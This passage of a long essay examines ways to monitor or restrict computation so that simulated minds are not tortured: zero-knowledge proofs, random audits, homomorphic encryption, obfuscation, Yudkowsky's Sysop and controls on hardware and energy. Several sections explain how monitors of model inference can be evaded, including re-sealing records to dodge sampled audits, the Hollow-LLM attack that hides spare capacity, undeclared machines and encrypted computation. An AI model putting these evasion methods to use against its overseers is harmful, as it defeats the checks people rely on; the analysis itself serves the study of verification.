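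The output of a language model is harder to prove. *DeepProve* (Gailly, Hishon-Rezaizadeh and colleagues, 2026) proved the output of GPT-2, a small model from 2019, at about 174 tokens (words or parts of words) a minute, and checking took between 1 and 3.7 seconds. In *Seal, Then Sample* (Lim and Yong, 2026), a complete proof for a model with 1.1 billion parameters took 1,256 seconds to produce and 17.7 seconds to check, and filled 26 megabytes. The model had taken 88 seconds to run in the whole-number form the proof required. On a graphics card it needed little more than a second per pass for short texts, so a monitor with such a card could perhaps have rerun the computation faster than it checked the proof.

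### Who does the extra work

The checker's share can be tiny even when the total overhead is huge, because the owner does most of the work. Let g be the owner's effort in producing a proof, divided by the effort of the original computation, and let r be the examination ratio as before. The share of resources left for ordinary computation is

1 / (1 + g + r).

The table applies this to several methods. The figure for specialised proofs comes from ChainSafe, a blockchain company. It cites a 2013 result by Thaler that proving that a matrix product is correct can take less than ten times as long as computing it.

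| Method | Owner's extra work (g) | Monitor's work (r) | Share left for ordinary computation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replay | 0 | 1 | 50% |
| zkVM proof at 100,000 times | 100,000 | near 0 | 0.001% |
| zkVM proof at 10,000 times | 10,000 | near 0 | 0.01% |
| Specialised proof of a matrix product | up to 10 | near 0 | at least 9% |
| Freivalds's check, 20 rounds, n = 10,000 | 0 | 0.006 | 99.4% |

Leitl's premise that the warden must be large is therefore false for these tasks, but his conclusion could still be true of the civilisation as a whole. Proving everything with a current zkVM would waste far more than his 90%. Replaying every computation would use fewer resources than proving it, but would repeat any suffering it involved.

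Proofs become worthwhile when many parties want to check the same computation. If a million monitors each replayed it because none trusted the others, they would use a million times the original resources, while one proof using 100,000 times the original would satisfy them all. Ethereum's full nodes all check the same computation. Thaler reported that proving all of Ethereum's activity would cost up to a million dollars a year, while each full node did only about $25 worth of computing. At a million dollars, a proof saves money overall only if it replaces the work of more than 40,000 nodes.

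Short proofs also ease the bottleneck at a computer's surface. Lloyd's one-kilogram cube could not send out enough data to describe what each of its minds was doing, but a single 300-kilobyte proof could in principle cover all of the cube's computation. Neuder (2026), in *A native zkEVM scales bandwidth, not just execution*, argues that proofs can help Ethereum handle more data as well as more computation. He warns, however, that in a naive design blocks would grow along with the computation they contained, and validators would lose the time they saved on checking to downloading larger blocks. A monitor would face a similar delay if it had to download every input as well as the proof.

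A proof that a program ran correctly doesn't show that the program was harmless. To show that, the owner would have to prove a statement such as "I ran this program, and the approved test cleared every state it passed through". The owner runs the test, however much intelligence that requires, and the monitor checks only the proof that it was run correctly. The proof must also cover the test's computation. If the test takes 1% as much computation as the program, and proving a computation with a zkVM takes 100,000 times as much computation as running it, then covering the test adds 1,000 times the program's original computation. If the test's definition of suffering is wrong, its result can be wrong even when the proof is valid.

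### Programs that arrive with a proof

A succinct proof covers one run of a program and is usually produced after that run. Proof-carrying code, which George Necula and Peter Lee introduced in 1996, relies on a proof that covers every run and is supplied before the program first runs. The program's recipient publishes a safety rule, and its author sends a formal proof that the program obeys the rule.

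Suppose the rule forbids a program to write outside its own memory, and the program fills a list of 100 places in a loop. The receiver's computer reads the code and works out a statement that must be true for the program to be safe, here that the position in the list always stays between 0 and 99. The author's proof shows that the position starts at 0, rises by 1 each time and stops at 99. The receiver's computer checks each step of the proof mechanically, even if finding the proof took ingenuity. If someone alters the program on the way, the required statement changes, and the receiver's computer rejects the program unless the proof still shows that it is safe.

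Once the receiver has checked the proof, the program can run for any length of time without further examination, so the examination ratio approaches zero as the run gets longer. Rice's theorem does not prevent this, because the receiver can refuse any program that lacks a valid proof, even a harmless one.

A ban on simulated suffering is hard to write as a rule because nobody can yet state "contains no suffering mind" as a formula. However, a program's author could prove that it never uses more than a kilobyte of memory and always stops within a million steps, and a monitor might accept this as enough to rule out a person. Such a proof would serve as one of Yudkowsky's nonperson predicates. It would clear a great deal of simple software with almost no effort, but it could not clear any citizen's mind.

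### Random audits

A monitor can also examine a random share of the computation and leave the rest alone. If a violation spans n independent checks and the monitor carries out each with probability s, the chance of missing it every time is (1 − s)^n. The chance of catching it is therefore

1 − (1 − s)^n.

Suppose that a monitor examines 1% of the hours in which a computer runs. It has a 99.996% chance of catching a torture simulation that lasts 1,000 hours, but only a 1% chance of catching one that lasts a single hour. Even in the long simulation, the victims would suffer for about 100 hours on average before the monitor looked. If the monitor examined only 0.01% of the hours, its chance of catching the long simulation would drop to about 10%.

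Shorter checks improve these odds at the same coverage. A monitor that examines 1% of minutes instead of 1% of hours has a 45% chance of catching a simulation that lasts an hour, and one that examines 1% of seconds is almost certain to catch it. But each check must cover enough of the computation for the monitor to recognise suffering. Short checks matter more on a fast computer, which may simulate an hour of a mind's experience in milliseconds. The length of a check should therefore be measured in steps of computation rather than in time.

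The same arithmetic applies to companies that sell access to AI models. *IMMACULATE* (Guo, Qu and colleagues, 2026) considers a company that secretly substitutes a cheaper model for 10% of requests. If auditing a substituted answer has a 1% chance of detecting the substitution, auditing about 3,000 randomly chosen requests catches the company with 95% probability. This number is the same whether the company handles a million requests or a billion. In tests, the system slowed the service by less than 1%.

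The result holds only if the company cheats often. If it cheated on one request in a million, the auditor would need about 300 million audits. Guo and colleagues also have the auditor send its own requests, disguised as an ordinary customer's. This can catch a company that cheats its customers, but not someone who simulates torture in private, because they have no customers for the auditor to impersonate.

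A violation can also be brief, affecting only one step of a long calculation. Lim and Yong divided a run of a model with 70 billion parameters into 163 parts and asked for proofs of five: two fixed parts and three chosen at random from the other 161. If one of those 161 was false, a single audit had a 1.9% chance of including it. The auditor would need 37 independent audits of the same kind of cheating for a 50% chance of including a false part at least once, and 160 for a 95% chance. The record of the run lacks the polynomial encoding that Babai and colleagues used, so one false part does not produce errors in the others.

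The owner must also be unable to predict or influence which parts are checked. In Lim and Yong's system, the owner seals a record of the whole computation before the parts are selected. If the selection depends only on the sealed record, a dishonest owner can alter the record slightly, see which parts the audit would examine, and try again until the audit would miss the false ones. With GPT-2, each attempt took 12.5 milliseconds, and an average of 1.64 attempts was enough to evade an audit of five random parts. The auditor can prevent this by accepting one sealed record and only then supplying a fresh random number.

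### Computers that nobody declares

All these methods start from a computation the owner has declared. A proof can show that a certain program turned a certain input into a certain output, but not what else the owner was running at the time. Lim and Yong say that even a complete proof with their method does not establish how much physical computing was done. They cite an attack called Hollow-LLM, in which an owner chooses secret model weights that satisfy all the equations but need far less work than the owner claims. The owner could then present a machine as fully occupied and use the spare capacity for something else.

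A monitor could try to close this gap by demanding an account of every machine's full capacity, as audits proposed for AI data centres would also have to do, but it can demand this only for machines it knows about. Suppose an owner has a hundred computers and declares ninety. The owner can supply a valid proof of every step run on the ninety and simulate torture on the other ten. Raising coverage of the declared computers from 1% to 100% would not make the monitor any more likely to find that simulation.

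## Computations that cannot be read

A monitor that found the owner's ten undeclared computers might still learn nothing from them. A computation is opaque if an observer cannot read its content even with full access to the machine. The two main cryptographic methods for making a computation opaque are homomorphic encryption, which hides the data a program works on, and obfuscation, which hides the program itself.

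### Computing on encrypted data

A computer normally has to decrypt data before it can do anything useful with it. An article in ACM Queue recounts that cryptographers noticed an exception in the RSA encryption system, where multiplying two encrypted numbers gives an encryption of their product. A system that allowed both addition and multiplication of encrypted bits could run any program, because those two operations are enough to build every logical circuit. Such a system is called fully homomorphic encryption, and Craig Gentry constructed the first one in 2009.

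In a toy version, the secret key is an odd number, say 101. To encrypt a bit, the owner adds it to a random multiple of 101 and a small even number, so a 1 might become 707 + 4 + 1 = 712 or 505 + 6 + 1 = 512. To decrypt, the owner divides by 101 and checks whether the remainder is odd (1) or even (0). Someone who knows neither the key nor the original bits can multiply 712 by 512 to get 364,544. When the owner divides this by 101, the remainder is 35, which is odd, so the result decrypts to 1, the correct answer for 1 × 1.

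The small even numbers make the key hard to find, but they also limit the calculation. The two remainders here, 5 and 7, had a product of 35. Multiplying by 712 again would raise this to 175, which is more than 101 and so leaves a remainder of 74. That is even, so the owner would get the wrong answer. Gentry's solution, called bootstrapping, is to run the decryption procedure on encrypted data, using an encrypted copy of the key. This produces a fresh encryption of the same bit with a small remainder, so the calculation can continue as long as the owner likes.

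With homomorphic encryption, a computer's operator cannot read a computation's inputs, outputs or anything in between without breaking the cryptography (Kun, 2026, *Updates on HEIR, the homomorphic encryption compiler project*). Nobody has proved the cryptography unbreakable. Its security assumes that certain mathematical problems are hard, and a fast method for solving every problem whose answers are quick to check would break it.

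The operations a computer performs are visible to it, but a program's owner can hide the program too by encrypting it as data for a simulated processor. The computer then repeats the same circuit for every tick of the simulated processor's clock, without revealing even when the program has finished. De Saint Gulhem's *COED Technologies* lists stopping loops and hiding the choice between branches among the difficulties of programming this way, because the point at which a loop stops or the branch chosen could reveal something about the data.

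A monitor can therefore learn upper limits on the program's memory and running time, but little else. A nonperson predicate would still work if it cleared every program smaller than a kilobyte, but not if it had to look for a mind inside the program.

### Programs that hide their own workings

Obfuscation scrambles a program so that anyone can run it on ordinary inputs and get ordinary outputs without being able to see how it works. Ideally, someone with the scrambled program would learn nothing beyond what they could learn by submitting inputs to the original. A 2001 result showed that this ideal is impossible in general (Buterin 2026, *Obfuscation*).

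Boaz Barak and his co-authors proved it by constructing programs whose secrets no scrambling can hide. Suppose a program contains two long random passwords, a and b. If it receives a, it returns b. If it receives the text of another program, it runs that program on a and reveals a secret if the result is b. Someone who can only submit inputs has almost no chance of learning the secret, because they would have to guess a password. But anyone who has a working copy of the program, however scrambled, can get the secret by giving the program its own text.

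The theorem rules out a method that perfectly hides every program. It doesn't show that a monitor could read any particular program, such as a simulated mind, because Barak's proof uses programs specially designed so that a secret can be extracted from any version of their code.

Researchers then pursued a weaker goal called indistinguishability obfuscation. If two programs of the same size give the same output for every input, nobody should be able to tell which of them a scrambled version came from. In 2020 Aayush Jain, Huijia Lin and Amit Sahai published a way to do this based on well-studied assumptions.

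This weaker guarantee would be enough to defeat a monitor looking for suffering. A torture simulation that takes no input and prints "finished" has the same output as a harmless program that has been padded to the same size and also prints "finished". A monitor could not tell the scrambled versions of the two programs apart without breaking the obfuscation.

Obfuscation is far too slow to use for hiding computations from a monitor. According to Buterin's *Obfuscation (Part II)* (2026), standard methods would take longer than the lifetime of the universe. A newer method, diamond iO, is much faster but relies on less tested assumptions. Buterin considers it still infeasible, though perhaps only a few improvements away from being practical for some uses.

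### How much an owner could hide

Homomorphic encryption already works on a small scale. Kun's team at Google has built software that converts ordinary programs into encrypted ones, and its examples include four small machine-learning models. Encrypted data is 10 to more than 40 times the size of the original, according to De Saint Gulhem's 2025 lecture. The slowdown is much worse, mostly because of bootstrapping. By one estimate, bootstrapping will probably never take less than about 1,000 times as much work as ordinary computation.

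The slowdown limits how much an owner can hide with a given supply of energy. At the efficiency of today's hardware, the 10^16 operations per second assumed for a human mind would use about 2.9 kilowatts. With a thousandfold slowdown, the same mind would need 2.9 megawatts. A 100-megawatt data centre could then run about 34,000 minds openly but only 34 encrypted. *Secure homes for digital people*, an essay about protecting people who live as software, guesses that obfuscation is slower by a factor of about 10^10. At that factor, one fully obfuscated mind would need 29 terawatts, more than humanity's total energy use.

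A monitor could thus reduce cruelty without reading any encrypted computation. If it caught every cruel simulation that ran openly, owners who switched to encryption could run only a thousandth as many on the same energy budget. But a civilisation with computronium could still hide an enormous number of victims. Lloyd's kilogram of ordinary matter could run 10^24 minds openly, so with a thousandfold slowdown it could run 10^21 in secret, given enough power and cooling.

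A monitor can use the same arithmetic to decide which machines to worry about. A sealed computer that uses ten kilowatts at today's efficiency can't be running an encrypted human mind at normal speed. It could run one at a few thousandths of normal speed, however, and that might be enough for someone who wanted to torture it. The monitor also needs to know how efficient the hardware is to calculate the limit.

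### A civilisation that has lost its keys

Tamsin Leake, a co-founder of the research group Orthogonal, posed a thought experiment about a superintelligence that finds a planet of computronium running an encrypted civilisation. Nobody has the keys any more. The civilisation might be happy or might consist mostly of torture, and the superintelligence has to decide whether to let it continue.

The question matters only if encrypted minds can have experiences. Jessicata (2025) argued in *Homomorphically encrypted consciousness and its implications* that they can if minds on ordinary computers can. Suppose an encrypted mind is conscious while its key is in the same room. Moving the key one centimetre away should make no difference, and neither should each further centimetre, even once the key is a light-year away. Destroying the key there should not affect the mind either, because nothing that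 happens that far away can immediately affect it.

This is a good argument for anyone who accepts its starting point. Someone who applies Chalmers's condition strictly could reject that starting point, but would then have to explain why a mind whose answers are the same after decryption feels nothing.

Even a perfect theory of experience wouldn't make it feasible to detect suffering directly in a securely encrypted computation, though one commenter on Leake's post thought an adequate theory should be able to do this. If encryption is secure, nobody can efficiently tell an encryption of one message from an encryption of another, even if they chose both messages themselves. An efficient test that distinguished encrypted torture from an encrypted holiday would therefore break the encryption.

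Another commenter proposed destroying the planet and using its matter to run minds without encryption. If encryption slows computation a thousandfold, the same matter could then support about a thousand times as many people. Leake objected that killing people is bad and that she cared more about existing people than about their possible replacements. She would accept wasting some computation to let the existing people live.

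The same commenter also offered an unravelling argument that secrecy is evidence against a civilisation. A civilisation that expected outsiders to approve of it could allow them limited access to its computation or supply proofs, perhaps succinct ones, of what was happening inside. The most acceptable civilisations would do so first. Those that stayed silent would then look worse on average, so the best of them would have reason to supply proofs too. Eventually only the most abhorrent civilisations would prefer silence, and an observer could assume the worst about any that stayed silent.

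Leake replied that this assumes civilisations have roughly similar values, and that a civilisation's fate reflects what its inhabitants wanted. A ruler might have encrypted everyone without asking them. In that case the secrecy is evidence about the ruler, but destroying the planet would kill the ruler's victims.

The argument also requires that decent civilisations can supply proofs. Suppose that 90 of every 100 encrypted civilisations are decent and ten are horrific. If every decent one supplies a proof, all those that supply none are horrific. But if half of the decent ones cannot, perhaps because they lost their keys before they knew that anyone would ask, 45 of the 55 civilisations without a proof are decent. The lack of a proof is strong evidence of cruelty only if almost every decent civilisation can supply one, and in Leake's case even a decent civilisation could not, because the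 keys are gone.

Computations may also be kept secret for innocent reasons. *Secure homes for digital people* proposes encryption to protect digital people from whoever owns the hardware they run on. *Cryptographic Life* describes hypothetical encrypted programs sent across hundreds of light-years to run on other civilisations' computers. Bradbury's brown dwarf shows why travellers might want this protection, since an owner who can't read or alter a mind has much less power to torture it.

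Some commenters would leave the civilisation alone. One suspected it had encrypted itself as a defence, perhaps against outsiders who exterminate societies with too much suffering. They also warned that a rule of destroying anything that might contain suffering would allow beings outside our universe to destroy us. Leake gave self-determination great weight but thought some suffering would be bad enough to override it.

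An observer that controls the hardware can stop the civilisation without killing anyone, by pausing the computation, saving its encrypted state and resuming it later. The inhabitants would not notice the gap. Pausing still deprives them of control over their future, and the pause could become permanent if nobody ever found a way to look inside. But it is much easier to justify than destruction, because a later observer can reverse it.

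### Sending in an inspector

A commenter suggested that the superintelligence could examine the civilisation without the key by encrypting a copy of itself and placing it inside the computation, where the copy could read the inhabitants' data. Leake agreed that this would solve the problem if anyone able to run the computation could also encrypt things into it.

Ben Livengood made a similar proposal in 2025 in response to jessicata. He later doubted that it would always work, because an observer might not be able to derive the public key used to encrypt new data from the evaluation key needed to run an encrypted computation.

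Common schemes don't require the public key for this purpose. In the toy scheme above, an ordinary 0 or 1 is a valid encryption of itself, with both random numbers set to zero. The main lattice-based schemes allow the same thing. The observer can therefore insert the inspector's program unencrypted, and anything the inspector computes from the inhabitants' data will be encrypted. The evaluation key must still be present, because the civilisation could not run without it.

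The observer outside would never learn what the inspector found, since the verdict would be encrypted too. But the inspector could act on it. Let v be 1 if it finds torture and 0 if it doesn't. The machine could then compute

next state = v × (safe state) + (1 − v) × (ordinary next state).

If v is 1, the safe state replaces the torture; otherwise v is 0 and nothing changes. The observer would enforce the ban without learning whether anyone had broken it.

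The inspector would have to work out how the inhabitants' world represents people, and one commenter asked how it could do this without a manual. Leake proposed giving the superintelligence access to the whole simulated world and letting it study that world for as long as it needed. This might require a vast amount of computation at a thousandth of normal speed. An inspector that used as much computation as the civilisation would double the planet's energy use, so encryption does not remove the overhead of monitoring.

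A more careful owner could also keep inspectors out. *Secure homes for digital people* suggests running most of a person's computation under homomorphic encryption, with a small obfuscated controller that verifies and decrypts the results. The controller could stop if somebody had altered the computation. Inspectors are therefore promising against homomorphic encryption used alone, but may fail if obfuscation becomes practical.

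### The lattice results of November 2026

An observer could also try to break the encryption. Most homomorphic schemes rely on lattices, which are grids of points in many dimensions. The underlying problem, called learning with errors, is to find secret numbers from many equations that are all slightly wrong. Plain versions need a large table of random coefficients, but structured versions are much more efficient because they generate the table from a few polynomials. *Build A Computer Out Of Polynomials* (Mui, 2025) describes a scheme whose polynomials have 65,536 coefficients, so one polynomial can replace a table of 4.3 billion numbers.

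An attacker might also be able to exploit the structure. On 30 November 2026 Anthropic published four papers with results found by an unreleased Claude model. One describes a quantum algorithm that solves certain structured-lattice problems faster than earlier methods, but only for keys far larger than those in use today. According to The Block's *'A complete nothingburger'* (2026), Anthropic said that this result lowered its long-term confidence in structured lattices, while the other three papers raised its confidence in unstructured ones.

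The Cryptography Incident Review Group, a panel of 21 cryptographers, assessed what this meant for ML-KEM and ML-DSA, two American standards that use structured lattices. According to MeriTalk's *Anthropic Research Reinforces Case for Post-Quantum Migration*, the panel found that the new attack would take far more computing power than the best earlier attacks, which are themselves impractical. The Tech Portal's *Anthropic's AI finds a theoretical way to attack quantum-resistant encryption* (2026) reports that the number of quantum operations required has at least 302 digits. Even at 10^40 operations per second, Lloyd's kilogram of matter would need at least 10^261 seconds to perform them.

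The results matter more for a civilisation with computronium than for anyone today, because an owner hiding a computation from a monitor as fast as Lloyd's one-kilogram computer would need much larger keys than are usual now. The panel was mainly concerned that larger keys add much less protection against quantum attacks than cryptographers had believed, as Free Press Journal's *Anthropic Says Claude Found A Theoretical Weakness In Quantum-Resistant Encryption* explains.

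A 302-digit number is at least about 2^1000, so for now the owner could use larger versions of the two standards to get up to roughly 1,000 bits of security before the new attack became easier than the older ones. The panel expects researchers to improve the new attack soon, which would lower that threshold. The panel's estimate doesn't apply directly to homomorphic schemes, which use much longer polynomials and different settings.

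CryptoPotato's *Vitalik Buterin Wants New Cryptography After Anthropic's Lattice Papers* reports Buterin's view that the results affect BFV and CKKS, two of the efficient homomorphic schemes, but not GSW, a very inefficient scheme that relies on plain learning with errors. An owner who no longer trusted structured lattices could therefore still hide a computation, but could do less hidden computation with each joule.

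A monitor could also save encrypted data and decrypt it later if a better attack appears. Decryption would come too late for the victims of a simulation that had already ended, but the prospect of it might deter an owner who expected to be alive when the attack arrived. It would still come in time for Leake's civilisation, which is paused with its state intact.

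## Refusing to run a computation instead of watching it

Encryption can stop a monitor from reading a computation, but it doesn't help an owner run a forbidden program on a computer that runs only approved ones. Nobody can show that a program is allowed without seeing what it does, so the computer never starts a hidden one. This kind of prevention builds the rule into the computer instead of relying on an inspector.

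Yudkowsky's Sysop would do this for all the matter in the Solar System. In his March 2001 reply to Bradbury, he called the interface between people and their computronium the "Sysop API". An API, or application programming interface, is a fixed set of requests that one piece of software can make of another. To write to a disk, for example, an ordinary program has to send a request to the operating system, which either writes the data or returns an error. Citizens would likewise have to send requests to the Sysop, even to use their own matter. Yudkowsky had said in March 2000 that the Sysop would normally carry out its users' instructions invisibly.

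At first, a powerful mind would have needed the interface only to reach "external reality", according to a passage that D. den Otter, another member of the list, quoted that month. That requirement would have stopped the mind from attacking its neighbours, but not from torturing people it simulated inside itself. The 2001 version also puts the owner's own computronium behind the interface, which would prevent such torture.

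### The critics of the interface

Yudkowsky challenged his critics to name one concrete thing they should be able to do but that a Sysop would forbid. He didn't count intangible qualities, such as having nanobots fully under one's own control.

Bradbury answered that he might make a conscious girlfriend who had a built-in memory of consenting to take herself apart after 24 hours, and who would then do so. Yudkowsky thought this was probably child abuse, but he wasn't sure. He imagined a woman who had concluded, without coercion or false beliefs, that she didn't mind being copied, modified and erased if it made someone a little happy. He thought using a copy of her might not be wrong, however horrifying it seemed.

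The two women could have almost identical minds, and both would sincerely remember consenting. An inspector who examined only their minds could not tell which memory was false, but the Sysop could, because it would have handled every request involved in making them. An interface therefore has an advantage over inspection when a computation's history determines whether it is prohibited, but the Sysop would have to keep a record of how every mind was made.

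The terms of the challenge excluded Worley's objection that nobody else should have a say over computronium his own machines had built. He also thought anarchy would work well for superintelligences, since they would not be too stupid or slow for it. The challenge is fair to people who value freedom for what it lets them do. But the philosopher Philip Pettit has argued that a slave with a kindly master is still unfree, because the master could interfere at any time. On that view, Worley loses something even if the Sysop never refuses him anything.

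Den Otter had a similar worry. He asked how people would react if a government proposed implanting everyone with a chip that monitored their behaviour and corrected it whenever they tried to harm someone. He guessed that most members of the list would strongly oppose it, and asked why greater intelligence should make such a system acceptable. The comparison fits citizens who live as software, because the computronium behind the interface would include their own brains.

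Fehlinger worried that even a good Sysop might eventually change in some unforeseen way, and he asked whether its clients could then leave. Yudkowsky replied that the Sysop would be a friendly superintelligence that had chosen the role rather than been programmed for it, and that it would give up the role if it no longer thought it best. In a catastrophe bad enough to break the system, people could leave in a "lifeboat" without a Sysop, although torture might then return to the universe. That August, Brian Atkins said people could get rid of the Sysop by convincing it that this was the friendliest thing to do.

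These answers work only while the Sysop's judgement is sound. Fehlinger asked about a Sysop whose judgement had failed, and that Sysop would decide whether to step down. An exit that needed no permission would solve his problem, but anyone who wanted to build a torture simulation could use it too.

### Prohibition lists and permission rules

An interface can allow everything except the computations on a prohibited list, or it can follow a permission rule, which allows a computation only after somebody has shown that it is acceptable. Atkins described the Sysop as the first kind, and said that everyone would be absolutely free except to interfere with people who did not want it.

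Corwin's game theory experiment, in which most of the simulated minds would be hurt and all would be deleted, shows why this is difficult to apply to simulations. Yudkowsky asked Corwin whether he would like to discover that he was only a model in someone's imagination and so had no rights. But before the experiment runs, none of the simulated minds exist to object to it. Under a prohibition list, the experiment runs unless the Sysop already recognises it as harmful, so the simulated minds suffer if the Sysop misses the harm. Under a permission rule, Corwin must first show that the simulated minds are not people. If he can't, he can't run the experiment, even if they would have felt nothing.

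With a list of prohibited programs, the enforcer does most of the work, because it must discover each new kind and describe it well enough for computers to recognise. Owners can try anything new, and the typical error is to run a harmful program that nobody foresaw. Under a permission rule, owners do most of the work because they must supply evidence that a program is acceptable, and the typical error is to refuse a harmless one. Owners can no longer experiment without asking, and they lose privacy unless they can prove that a program is acceptable without revealing it.

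The two rules give different results only for programs that nobody has been able to classify. Suppose that a share q of these are prohibited, and let k again be the ratio of a prohibited program's harm to a harmless program's good. Refusing them all is better than allowing them all if qk is greater than 1 − q, which means that

q > 1 / (1 + k).

Suppose running a prohibited program is k times as bad as refusing a permitted one. If k is 1, a civilisation should refuse unclassified programs only if more than half of them are prohibited. If k is 100, it should refuse them if more than about 1% are prohibited. A rule that only approved programs may run therefore makes sense for programs that might contain minds, while a list of prohibited programs is enough for those that could at worst do minor damage.

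Yudkowsky's nonperson predicates are a rule for deciding which of its own models of people an AI may run. A commenter pointed out that the rule would forbid certain detailed simulations but still let the AI reason about people in the abstract, and Yudkowsky agreed that this distinction was important. Corwin could likewise prove theorems about his players without running them, although this might not answer his question.

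A narrow prohibition can also restrict much more than the act it names. In *Is Extropian-ism doomed?*, Bradbury (2001) considered a ban on erasing conscious beings against their will. He argued that stored minds would eventually use up all the available matter, leaving no room to explore new possibilities. Samantha Atkins replied that minds have many memories in common, so they would take up less space than he feared, and that they would not all have to run at once. She added that if further exploration did require killing someone, people should stop exploring.

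She was right that storage is plentiful, but a growing population would still fill it. If each mind needs 10^15 bits and the Solar System can store 10^52 bytes, as Yudkowsky estimated, ten billion minds that double in number every year would fill it in about 93 years. If minds shared memories so efficiently that each took a thousandth of the space, filling it would take only ten years longer. A ban on erasing minds therefore also needs a limit on creating them.

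### Doctorow's objection and programs that run other programs

In December 2011 the novelist and digital-rights campaigner Cory Doctorow told a hackers' conference in Berlin that nobody knows how to build a general-purpose computer that runs every program except one that somebody dislikes. His talk, *The Coming War on General Computation* (Doctorow, 2011), argued that politicians misunderstand what kind of thing a computer is. Legislators can ban hands-free phones in cars, because a car without one is still a car. Doctorow compared computers instead to wheels, since nobody can make a wheel that works for everyone except bank robbers.

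Doctorow argued that the closest anyone can come to building a computer that refuses to run particular programs is one with spyware that enforces somebody else's rules over the owner's objections. His example was Sony, which put hidden software on six million audio CDs. The software stopped other programs from reading the music files and made the operating system misreport what was running. He later called the general-purpose nature of computers "an iron law of nature" in *Dead canary in the coalmine*.

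Taken literally, his claim about a single program is false, because a computer can easily refuse one particular file by comparing every new program with it. But the owner can then change a line and try again, so a useful ban has to cover every program that does the same thing. Rice's theorem shows that no test can identify all of those programs and no others.

The problem is made worse by interpreters, which are programs that read another program as data and carry out its instructions one at a time. Turing showed in 1936 that a single machine can do this for every possible program. A computer that allows even one unrestricted interpreter can therefore run any program, given enough memory and time. A computer that could not perform some calculation in any form could not run such an interpreter, so it would not be general-purpose. Doctorow's objection is therefore stronger than he made it sound,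 because the obstacle is logical and not just a lack of know-how.

Interpreters are also widespread. Web browsers contain them, and since 2021 the formulas in Microsoft Excel have been able to express any computation. Interpreters can even appear where a program's designers never intended them. In 2021 Google's Project Zero described an attack on iPhones hidden in an image file. The image format included simple logical operations on pixels, and the attackers combined more than 70,000 of them with a software bug to build a small computer inside the program that decoded the image. A phone that allowed only approved programs would still have run the attack, because the image decoder was an approved program.

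The objection would be much weaker against a ban on suffering if Searle were right that running a program is not enough to produce consciousness, because a civilisation could use only hardware that cannot be conscious and let people run any program they liked. But if running the right program is enough to create a mind, an interpreter can also create one by running that program.

A permission rule can stop permitted programs from running forbidden ones by refusing all interpreters. Some programming languages help by setting a fixed limit on every loop, so every program must stop. But a program limited to 10^30 steps can still interpret a simulated mind for almost that long. To exclude such programs, the rule would also have to refuse any program that might contain a hidden interpreter, which would rule out a large share of modern software.

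The Sysop could instead approve each interpreter together with its input. But if an approved program accepts messages while running, a message may contain another program. The Sysop would then have to approve the messages as well, which could mean checking every sentence one citizen sends to another.

A less restrictive option is to approve only interpreters that request the Sysop's permission before running anything. An owner could try to evade this by writing a second interpreter inside the first and disguising it as a game. Owners would therefore have to prove that their programs contain no hidden interpreter, and many harmless programs would have no such proof. The Sysop could also allow unrestricted interpreters and examine what they do, but it would then be monitoring computation again, with the overhead of doing so.

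The remaining option is to limit memory. A program cannot simulate a mind whose state doesn't fit into the available memory, however many interpreters the owner nests. The Sysop can enforce this limit without understanding the program, but it has to stop owners from linking small computers together, and everyone loses the use of large private computers.

EFF-Austin's *Not a war on computing* replied to Doctorow that data storage and heavy computation were moving from personal computers to the cloud. This would put cloud companies in a position similar to the Sysop's, since they can set rules on their own machines without installing spyware on customers' laptops. They still face the interpreter problem, because many customers rent machines to run programs they choose themselves.

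### Controlling matter, energy and manufacturing

Besides memory, an authority could control energy, raw materials or the factories that make computers. Such controls work even on encrypted programs, because nobody has to read the programs. But the controls can prevent a prohibited computation only if it needs more resources than the authority lets people have without a licence.

Estimates of the computing power one human mind needs differ by orders of magnitude. Joseph Carlsmith, in a 2020 report for the foundation Open Philanthropy, thought that 10^15 operations per second were more likely than not enough to match the brain's abilities, and put the chance that more than 10^21 are needed below 10%. In their 2008 roadmap for copying brains into software, Sandberg and Bostrom estimated that modelling individual neurons and their signals would take 10^18, and that including the electrical behaviour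 of each part of a neuron would take 10^22.

An Nvidia H100, a data-centre chip released in 2022, performs about 10^15 operations per second and uses 700 watts. At Carlsmith's central estimate, one chip would be fast enough to run a mind. If a mind needs 10^18 operations per second, it would take 1,000 chips and 700 kilowatts. At 10^22, it would take ten million chips and seven gigawatts, about the output of several large power stations. Whether controlling inputs such as chips and power is already hopeless or quite practical for now therefore depends on how much detail a mind requires.

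Simulating a brain could require more chips for memory than for speed. The brain has at least 10^14 connections between neurons, and storing one byte for each would fill the memory of 1,250 H100s. But an owner willing to run the simulation extremely slowly could store the same data on five large hard disks.

Yudkowsky also asked whether a mind simpler than a human's could be sentient. If so, a sentient mind could run on a less powerful computer. In 2024 researchers published a simplified simulation of a fruit fly's entire brain, with about 140,000 neurons, that runs on a laptop. Nobody knows whether such a model feels anything. If it does, and flies matter morally, an authority would have to license laptops to control these simulations.

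The minimum energy needed to run a mind will also fall as computers improve. Suppose an authority allows each person a tenth of the energy that one mind needs today. If the energy used per operation halves every three years, in about ten years that allowance will be enough to run a mind. The authority would have to keep lowering the limit, even for computers that people had already bought legally.

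With computronium, the minimum power and matter needed to run a mind would be very small. A mind that needed 10^16 operations per second would use 29 microwatts at the Landauer limit, so an AA battery storing 10,000 joules could run it for about 11 years. Its memory could fit into a tenth of a microgram of matter at Lloyd's density of one bit per atomic nucleus, far less than the mass of a grain of sand.

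A project that needs a star's whole output, by contrast, would be impossible to build secretly. The Sun emits 3.8 × 10^26 watts, and collectors that captured all of it at Earth's distance would have an area about 550 million times the surface of the Earth. An authority could intervene long before they were finished. At the Landauer limit for room temperature, a computer with this much power could run more than 10^31 minds.

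Controlling inputs can therefore prevent the largest atrocities even where it cannot prevent small ones. If ten billion owners each have enough resources to run 1,000 minds, no single owner can torture more than 1,000 at once, and all of them together can torture at most ten trillion. That is still horrifying, but it is a tiny fraction of what one owner could do with a star. The same limit would help little against a dangerous self-improving program that could do its damage from a small computer.

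Machines that can make many different things also weaken control of manufacturing. Doctorow expected 3D printers to provoke demands like those for restricted computers, and in 2026 New York became the first American state to require printers to have built-in blocking of gun parts. Farrar explains in *"Blueprint Blocking" is New York's New Battleground Against Ghost Guns* that printers will compare each design with a database of known parts and refuse close matches. The state plans to introduce this in 2029, or later if an expert panel finds it isn't yet feasible.

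California's law, signed in September, is written as a permission rule. According to *California Signs 3D Printer Gun-Blocking Bill Into Law* (2026), a printer could not print a file until an algorithm had determined that the file would not produce a firearm. The requirement depends on an industry standard that does not exist yet, and it may never take effect. If the algorithm only looks for known gun parts, California's rule will work like New York's list, because both will let an unfamiliar design through.

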